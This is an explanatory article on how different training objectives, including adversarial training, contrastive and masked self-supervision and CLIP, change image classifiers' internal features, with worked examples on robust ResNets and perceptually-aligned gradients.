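# How the training objective changes the internal mechanisms of image classifiers

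## The four training objectives and how a network's insides are tested

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of simple arithmetic using constants called weights. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a single number, the loss. The training objective is the rule that defines the loss.

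Two networks with the same layout and number of weights can be trained with different objectives. Engineers train image networks on labelled photographs, on photographs altered slightly to mislead the network (adversarial training), on photographs without labels, and on pictures paired with captions. The features of adversarially trained networks and of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, look different to people from those of an ordinary classifier. It is hard to tell how much of such a difference comes from the objective, because the data, the architecture and chance also affect a network's internals. These differences raise the practical question of whether an operation on the internals that works with one set of weights also works with another.

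### Layers, units and two architectures

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations, combines them using its weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of responses with one value per location. This map is called a channel, and "unit" and "neuron" both mean a channel in these networks.

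The convolutional network in most of the comparisons is ResNet-50, one of a family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed after they saw deeper plain networks train worse than shallower ones. Its building block computes

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where a few convolutional layers compute a correction $F(x)$ and a shortcut adds the block's own input back in. After an opening convolution and a pooling step come four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The maps shrink from 56×56 positions in the first stage to 7×7 in the last, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Averaging each final map over its 49 positions leaves one vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers, and the final linear layer turns it into scores, $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, one for each category $c$. There are 1,000 categories in the usual training set, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million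 labelled training photographs.

The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), uses no convolutions. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. The network adds a learned position vector to each token and includes one extra token, the class token, in the sequence. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector, much as a ResNet block does. After the last layer, a classification head uses the class token to predict the image's class. ViT-Base has 12 layers, tokens of width 768 and 3,072 hidden coordinates in each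 MLP. In a transformer, "unit" means one of these hidden coordinates.

### Labels, with and without an adversary

The standard objective is cross-entropy on labels. A function called the softmax first converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability on that label:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}.$$

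Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A probability of 0.9 on the right label gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole set. The loss depends only on the probability given to the right label, so the network can use a texture, an outline or a typical background equally well if it predicts the label.

Networks with this training have a well-known weakness. Changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can flip the answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the remedy into the objective itself:

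$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum runs over perturbations $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ and picks the one that hurts most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even there. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent approximates it. If the rule is that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, one step is

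$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

that is, move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then use the projection $\Pi$ to pull the image back inside the allowed range. After several such steps the optimiser updates the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one.

To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though they concede that a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist. They also found that robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, still had only 46% accuracy under a strong attack.

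This formula is useful for comparing objectives because $\varepsilon$ can be adjusted. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. As $\varepsilon$ grows, faint patterns lose their value however well they predict the label, because a permitted perturbation can erase or reverse them.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised training takes its target from the image itself. Several methods do this, and they differ enough that we can infer little about what a network has learned from the term "self-supervised" alone.

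In contrastive learning, the network has to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as belonging together. The method SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, makes two versions of every image in a batch of $N$ by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. For a matching pair $(i, j)$ the loss is

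$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z$ is the network's output vector for a version, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss punishes near misses. The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ versions in the batch. At the default batch of 4,096 images, then, the network must pick one right partner out of 8,191 candidates. The choice of alterations decides what the network can ignore. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. Without colour distortion, the network could solve the task by matching colours.

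DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has no wrong partners to reject. It uses two copies of one architecture, a student and a teacher, whose outputs pass through a softmax to become distributions $P_s$ and $P_t$ over $K$ dimensions with no names attached. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image:

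$$\min_{\theta_s} \sum_{x \in \{x_1^g, x_2^g\}} \; \sum_{x' \in V,\, x' \ne x} -P_t(x) \cdot \log P_s(x').$$

The teacher gets only the two large crops $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$. The student gets all the crops in $V$, including small ones, so it has to predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computes from most of it. The teacher receives no gradient, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, but two operations on the teacher's output prevent this. Subtracting a running average ("centering") stops one dimension from dominating, and a low softmax temperature ("sharpening") stops the output from becoming uniform. Caron and colleagues found that the averaged teacher outperforms the student throughout training, so the student always learns from a somewhat better network. *Unsupervised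 Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports the same pattern on ImageNet.

The masked autoencoder works on pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid 75% of the patches, which leaves 49 of 196 for the encoder, and trained a small decoder to fill in the rest. With $M$ for the set of hidden patches and $\hat{x}_i$ for the reconstruction of patch $i$, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

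$$\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2.$$

A network trained to predict missing pixels benefits from representing anything that helps with the prediction, whether or not it relates to the image's category. In experiments with a ViT-Large, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while further training the whole encoder with labels brought accuracy to 84.9%. The encoder evidently holds much information about categories, but a single linear layer cannot extract all of it.

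None of these networks is a classifier when its training ends. Researchers discard SimCLR's projection head and the masked autoencoder's decoder, then use labels to fit a classifier on top of the encoder. A comparison with a standard network should therefore cover the encoder and exclude the fitted layer.

### Matching images to captions

CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

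$$-\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ji}/\tau)} \right].$$

The left term chooses a caption for each image, and the right term chooses an image for each caption. Take an invented batch of three pairs and a temperature of 0.1, with these values of $s_{ij}/\tau$:

| | "a sleeping dog" | "a yellow bus" | "a ripe lemon" |
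|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| photo of the bus | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| photo of the lemon | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the dog photo, the softmax along the row gives the right caption a probability of 0.91, for a loss of 0.09, and the bus photo has the same values. The lemon photo is as close to "a yellow bus" as to its own caption, so its own caption gets only 0.47, for a loss of 0.76. The average loss across the rows is 0.32. Down the columns, the losses are 0.09, 0.35 and 0.24, which average 0.23, so the loss for the batch is about 0.27. If all nine scores were equal, it would be log 3, or 1.10. Moving the lemon photo away from the bus caption would reduce the loss fastest, and to do that the encoders must represent something besides yellow. The original CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so a batch would usually have contained many wrong captions that nearly matched a photo.

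CLIP can classify images without a fitted layer. Its text encoder turns a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector, and CLIP picks the category whose vector is closest to the image's.

### Features and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the colour red. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in a layer's output. Each axis corresponds to one neuron, so a feature has a neuron of its own only if its direction lies along an axis.

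A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, an arrangement called superposition. In one of the small artificial networks studied by Elhage and colleagues, five features that were seldom active shared two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Suppose one of the five is active at strength 1. A later layer that reads the features off by dot product gets 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU with a small threshold removes the four false readings. Superposition fails when several features are active at once, so it is useful only for features that are rarely active. It can also make a single neuron respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, where superposition has to be measured indirectly.

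Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for recovering the directions. They approximate an activation vector $a$ as $\hat{a} = b + \sum_k f_k d_k$, where the $d_k$ are directions from a learned dictionary much larger than the layer. Training minimizes the sum of the error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ and a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients $f_k$ at zero. The dictionary depends partly on the size and penalty the researcher chooses and on the autoencoder's random initialization, so it is only an estimate of the network's features.

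Researchers can learn what a unit or direction responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. These images don't show whether the network's answer depends on it, so researchers intervene by changing its activation and checking whether the answer changes.

In ablation, the simplest intervention, researchers set a unit to zero or to its average value and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the network depends on the unit. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because other units may carry the same information. Researchers can also reset one layer's weights to their initial values or to new random ones, leave the other layers as trained, and measure the remaining accuracy. They can remove a direction $v$ of length one from an activation $a$ by subtracting the component along $v$, which gives $a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$, or strengthen the direction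 by adding a multiple of $v$. The most demanding intervention feeds activations from the early layers of network A into the later layers of network B, usually through a small fitted map because the two networks use different coordinates. If B still classifies well, A's activations contained the information B's later layers need, though a map that is too flexible may perform some of the computation itself.

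### Three senses of "it transfers"

Suppose a researcher finds that a unit in the third stage of a standard ResNet-50 responds to printed text, and that zeroing it removes a certain kind of error. The claim that this finding "transfers" to a robust ResNet-50 could mean three things.

A finding about one network could transfer to the robust network in three senses. In transfer by position, the unit with the same number in the same layer of the robust network has the same function. In transfer by procedure, repeating the original search in the robust network finds a unit or direction, in any location, whose removal has the same effect. This is a claim about the method, and it can hold even if the two networks represent text differently. In transfer by mapping, the researcher fits a map between the two activation spaces, uses it to translate the text direction, and edits the robust network along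 the translated direction without a new search, which produces the expected effect. This is the strongest evidence that the networks share a feature, as long as the map is too simple to have constructed the feature from other information.

Transfer by position is a sensible thing to ask about layers, because every ResNet-50 has the same ones in the same order. For units it fails before the objective even comes into it. Take a transformer's MLP, which computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Reorder its hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$, and reorder the next weights to match:

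$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output for any input. A layer with 3,072 hidden units has 3,072! such orderings, and training does not favor any of them. The random initial weights and the random order of the training images, both set by a number called the seed, determine which unit learns which feature. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can therefore both contain a detector for dog snouts, at unit 12 in one run and at unit 2,950 in the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that most measures of similarity between internal activations ignore the order of the neurons for this reason.

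Even the right reordering may not be enough. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. A feature might have its own neuron in one network but be spread over several in the other.

Any claim about an objective therefore needs a control with the same objective and a different seed. For example, the best-matching units of a standard and a robust network might have an average correlation of 0.5 across a set of test images. That number alone doesn't show whether adversarial training made a difference. If two standard networks trained from different seeds also reach only 0.5, this measure detects no effect of the robust objective. If they reach 0.8, the robust objective, or something else that changed with it, probably had an effect. Several pairs of seeds are better than one, because a single pair gives a poor estimate of the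 normal variation. Interventions need the same control, because an edit's failure to transfer from a standard to a robust network is informative only if the edit does transfer between two standard networks.

### What else changes with the objective

The seed control accounts for chance variation but not for other differences that come with an objective, and the published networks vary a great deal in these.

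| Network | Training data | Architecture | Other differences from a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | the same | perturbed inputs; often lower accuracy on clean images |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | the same | stronger colour distortion, blur, much larger batches |
| DINO | ImageNet without labels | ResNet-50 or vision transformer | many crops per image, averaged teacher |
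| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet without labels | vision transformer | three quarters of each image missing in training |
| CLIP | 400 million image-caption pairs | altered ResNet or vision transformer | text encoder, batches of 32,768 |

Robust ResNets provide the cleanest comparison of training objectives. For example, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five publicly available ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. A trend across such a series is good evidence about the objective's effect. However, accuracy on unaltered images changes along with robustness, so an internal difference could be due more to lower accuracy than to robustness.

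SimCLR and supervised training work best with different augmentations, so published networks tend to differ in both objective and augmentation. When Chen and colleagues moved from the weakest colour distortion they tried to the strongest, with blur added, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, while that of a supervised ResNet-50 fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. Geirhos and colleagues found that SimCLR models coped unusually well with noise and low contrast, but so did supervised networks trained with the same augmentations, which suggests that the augmentations were responsible rather than self-supervision. Their result concerned outputs, but differences in internal mechanisms could also be wrongly attributed to the objective.

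CLIP is much further from a matched comparison. Its training set has about 300 times as many images as ImageNet, and they are a different kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models and found that a larger training set improved accuracy on distorted images more than any other factor they compared, including architecture. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 also differs from the standard one. Radford and colleagues changed its opening layers and its downsampling, added blurring before the feature maps shrink, and replaced the final averaging with an attention layer. So when a CLIP network contains something that a standard ResNet-50 lacks, the captions are one of several possible explanations.

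The direct test would be to train a network with labels, or with no text at all, on CLIP's own images, but outsiders can't do this because the dataset is unreleased. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that other groups have trained open versions of CLIP on public data. One group reconstructed the original collection from its search queries. Another used LAION, a public dataset whose makers used the original CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep, so a CLIP model trained on LAION is not fully independent of the original.

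## Robust ResNets: gradients and features that look right to people

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Drawn as a picture, the gradient of a standard network looks like noise. In a robust network, it tends to trace the object, and repeatedly changing a photograph in the direction of the gradient makes it look like the chosen class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) named this property "perceptually-aligned gradients". Much of the evidence for it consists of pictures that the researchers themselves looked at and described.

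### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small artificial problem to explain why the two objectives favour different features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are independent and normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

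Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A classifier that looks only at the sign of $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, and one that looks at the sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time. Averaging the 900 weak features removes most of their noise:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=2}^{901} x_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0.1\,y,\ \tfrac{1}{900}\right).$$

The average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label for 99.87% of points. Minimising ordinary classification loss will therefore put a lot of weight on the weak features.

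Suppose an adversary can change every feature by at most 0.2. If it subtracts $0.2\,y$ from each weak feature, the mean of their average moves from $0.1\,y$ to $-0.1\,y$, and the classifier is right for only 0.13% of points. This change is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The same attack doesn't change the sign of the strong feature, because it only moves a value of 1 to 0.8.

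Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature and the others non-robust features. The non-robust features predict the label just as well on new data, so they are not a mistake or a sign of overfitting. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) later took up the same idea for photographs. It cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that adversarial perturbations may work by flipping features that really predict the label.

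Adversarial training makes a linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$ discard the weak features because an attack can lower the margin by more than they raise it. The margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the worst attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. One unit of weight on feature $i$ therefore adds $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a weak feature adds 0.1 and the attack subtracts 0.2, a net loss of 0.1. The strong feature adds 0.9, which leaves a net gain of 0.7. A feature helps under attack only if its correlation with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues proved a version of this for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, with slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$). Standard training gives it more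 than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one, while adversarial training gives it accuracy $p$ in both cases.

They also proved that no other classifier can avoid the trade-off in this problem. Let $a$ be the fraction of cases in which a classifier contradicts both kinds of evidence when $x_1$ and the weak features point to the same label, and let $b$ be the fraction in which it sides with $x_1$ when they conflict. Without an attack, the weak features as a group point to the correct label, and $x_1$ agrees with them with probability $p$. The error rate is then

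$$\text{clean error} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Under the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. With probability $p$ the strong feature is right and conflicts with them, and otherwise both are wrong, which gives

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error},$$

where the inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the problem itself.

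Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their problem assumes no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, which may not hold for photographs, since people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. They looked for the same pattern in a real but simple task, telling handwritten fives from sevens with a linear classifier. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training removed the weight from pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, and raised accuracy under attack from 15% to 75%. When they instead deleted the weakly correlated pixels by hand and trained in the ordinary way on a few strongly correlated ones, the classifier was even more robust than with adversarial training, so in this task the choice of features accounts for the robustness.

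Robust training also makes deep networks less accurate on unaltered images. The robust ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained on ImageNet classified 57.9% of unaltered test images correctly, against 76.1% for the standard network. Under attack, the robust network classified 35.2% correctly and the standard network 0.1%.

### What the gradient pictures compare

The toy model explains why a robust network ignores some features, but it doesn't imply that the remaining ones look right to people. That requires an additional argument. People don't notice the small perturbations used in training, so Tsipras and colleagues expect a network that has learned to ignore them to use features more like the ones people use.

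To see which pixels most affected the loss, they computed its gradient with respect to the input for standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For display, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while the standard networks' gradients had no pattern they could recognise.

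They then moved images much further along the gradient. One of the robust Restricted ImageNet networks had been trained against changes of up to 1 in $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of this size spread equally across them alters each by less than one of 255 brightness steps. For these pictures, the researchers raised the limit to 40, or about 26 steps per value, for both robust and standard networks. Raising the loss within that limit produced images that looked like members of another class when the network was robust, and noisy copies of the originals when it was standard. The researchers judged the resemblance to another class themselves, and they describe these experiments as exploratory.

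### Inverting a representation and maximising a unit

A class score combines everything in the last layer, so a meaningful gradient for the score doesn't show what the individual units respond to. Engstrom and colleagues examined the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 passes to its final linear layer, written $R(x)$. They trained the robust networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly, and compared them with standard networks on Restricted ImageNet and full ImageNet.

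Their test of the whole vector is called feature inversion. It starts from one image $x_1$ and changes the pixels until the network's representation is close to that of a different image $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_\delta \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

Suppose $x_1$ shows a dog and $x_2$ a crab. In a standard network, the optimiser can bring the two representations close together while $x_1'$ still looks like the dog, so the network assigns nearly the same 2,048 numbers to two pictures that look nothing alike to a person. In a robust network, $x_1'$ ends up resembling the crab. Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they started from other photographs or from random noise, and when the target belonged to an ImageNet category absent from the training set. The robust representation therefore holds information about visible content beyond what the training labels required.

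The researchers also limited how far the image could move from $x_1$ and measured how close the optimiser could bring its representation to the target, as a fraction of the target's length. A small distance was enough for the standard network, but the robust network's match stayed poor until the allowed distance was far larger than the training budget of 3. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends well beyond that budget. A difference within the budget would be unsurprising, because the training directly limits how much the output can change there. Whether the reconstructed images resemble the target remains a visual judgement.

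For single units, the procedure is simpler. The optimiser maximises one coordinate,

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_\delta R(x_0 + \delta)_i,$$

from a photograph or a noise image $x_0$. The allowed distance was 1,000, which is no limit at all, since no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart. In standard networks the unit's activation rose easily, but the pictures usually looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. In robust networks, one unit tended to produce the same recognisable content from different starting images. The researchers labelled some of the units "stripes" and "red limbs", and could add stripes to an animal by stopping the optimiser as soon as the chosen unit's activation exceeded that of all the others.

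Researchers often get better-looking pictures from standard networks by shifting or rotating the image at every step, or by penalising noise, which rules out many of the unnatural images an optimiser would otherwise find. Engstrom and colleagues object that it then becomes hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the added preference for natural images. They also compared their results with such pictures for two standard networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16, and still found the robust network's units easier to recognise. This comparison is looser than the one between the two ResNet-50s because GoogLeNet and VGG16 differ from the robust network in architecture as well as training.

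### Generating images with a classifier

If following the gradient of a class score produces images that look like the class, a classifier can generate pictures without being trained to. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. To make a picture of a class, they fitted a normal distribution to the class's training images, drew a blurry, mostly shapeless starting image from it, and took 60 gradient steps that raised the class score while staying within distance 40 of the start.

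This experiment includes two measures that don't depend on the researchers' visual judgment, but they give opposite rankings of the robust ResNet and BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier assigns confident and varied labels to the generated images. The robust ResNet scored 259.0, higher than BigGAN's 233.1 and closer to the 331.9 of real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's feature space, and lower values are better. The ResNet scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4.

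Santurkar and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their images being, in effect, adversarial examples. Such images often fool other networks too, so they can raise the scoring classifier's confidence without looking more realistic. The second measure is probably the better guide to realism, and the robust classifier does far worse on it. The classifier also had a lower Inception Score than BigGAN on CIFAR-10, 7.5 against 9.2.

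The classifier that produced the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so recognisable gradients evidently don't require high accuracy. They also don't guarantee that a network bases its answer on the object itself. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-versus-zebra classifier with a limit on the change to each pixel instead of an $\ell_2$ budget, it associated horses with blue sky, and attempts to turn a zebra into a horse changed the background.

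### Which kinds of training produce aligned gradients

Three lines of work help to separate the effect of the adversary from the effects of lower accuracy and of robustness itself.

Kaur and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

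They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ added, and didn't use adversarial training in their main experiments. Changing an image along the smoothed network's gradient, up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40, again produced images that looked like the target class. With $\sigma = 1.0$ the images tended to show a single object, while with $\sigma = 0.25$ they had parts of the object scattered across them. The effect therefore doesn't require searching for worst-case perturbations during training. It's less clear how much of it comes from the trained weights, because the researchers averaged each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is known to make even an ordinary network's gradients look cleaner.

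A network also doesn't need to be very robust for its gradients to look right to people. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained the same wide ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 with five budgets, which limit how far any single pixel value may move. The attack in the last two columns takes ten gradient steps.

| Training budget | Accuracy without attack | Under attack of 4/255 | Under attack of 8/255 |
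|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

All four adversarially trained networks, including the one with a budget of 1/255, had gradients that the researchers judged to match the image. That network is as accurate as the standard one, so lower accuracy can't explain its gradients. This removes one of the main confounds in comparing standard and robust networks, at least for CIFAR-10 and when gradients are judged by eye. *MAGIC* (2022) uses the same observation to generate images with a classifier trained on a low budget so that it stays accurate.

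Aggarwal and colleagues also measured a benefit of adversarial training. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits without further training. Accuracy on the digits was 54% for the standard network, 76% with a budget of 1/255 and 69% with a budget of 8/255. Training with the weakest random noise instead of adversarial perturbations gave almost 75%. Weak perturbations of either kind evidently led the networks to learn features that the two sets of digits share.

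Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on unaltered images only and added a term to the loss that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\; g(x, c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a direction meant to make $x$ look more like $c$. Their best source for $g$ was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It can estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more likely, either in general or for a given class. The difference between the two estimates is the part specific to the class. They also tried simpler directions, such as the one from $x$ to the average image of class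 $c$ or to an arbitrary training image of that class.

The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a strong suite of attacks called AutoAttack, were as follows.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 | Per-pixel attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
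| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Controlling the gradient's direction thus produces considerable robustness without any adversarial images, although here it reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same data, the diffusion-based method was more accurate than adversarial training, both under the $\ell_2$ attack (61.0% against 43.0%) and without an attack (85.8% against 72.8%).

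The table gives weaker support to the idea that resembling human perception makes the network robust. Most of the robustness can be gained by training gradients to point towards blending one particular picture of a frog into any photograph, which isn't how a person would say to turn the photograph into a frog. The better-motivated directions add several percentage points. Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger $\lambda$ made the generated images more recognisable and the networks more robust, but a larger $\lambda$ also constrains the gradient more tightly, which could cause both effects.

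### Robustness off the image manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation of the phenomenon and a way to measure it. They start from the idea that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. If we treat that part as a smooth surface, or manifold, then at any image $x$ some small changes stay on the surface and produce another plausible image, while most changes leave it and look like noise. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the directions that stay on the surface, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the component of a random perturbation $u$ that leaves it. A network $f$ is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

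$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho.$$

A small $\rho$ means that the component that leaves the surface accounts for little of the network's response to noise.

For very small perturbations, this is the same as a statement about the gradient. The change in output is then approximately $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If $u$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the expected square of this change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. For the off-surface component it is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2$, so the ratio becomes

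$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The gradient's off-surface share is the fraction of its squared length that points off the surface of natural images. For example, suppose images have only two pixels and natural images lie along the horizontal axis. A gradient of $(3, 1)$ has an off-surface share of $1/(9+1) = 0.1$. A gradient of $(1, 3)$ has a share of 0.9, so following it leads mainly away from natural images.

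This would explain why following the gradient of an off-manifold robust network leads to plausible pictures. To explain why the gradient also highlights the object, Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, the parts that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the parts that don't. If cats and dogs are photographed against unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one with perfect knowledge of how the images arise, lie entirely within the signal. They hypothesize that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie within the signal.

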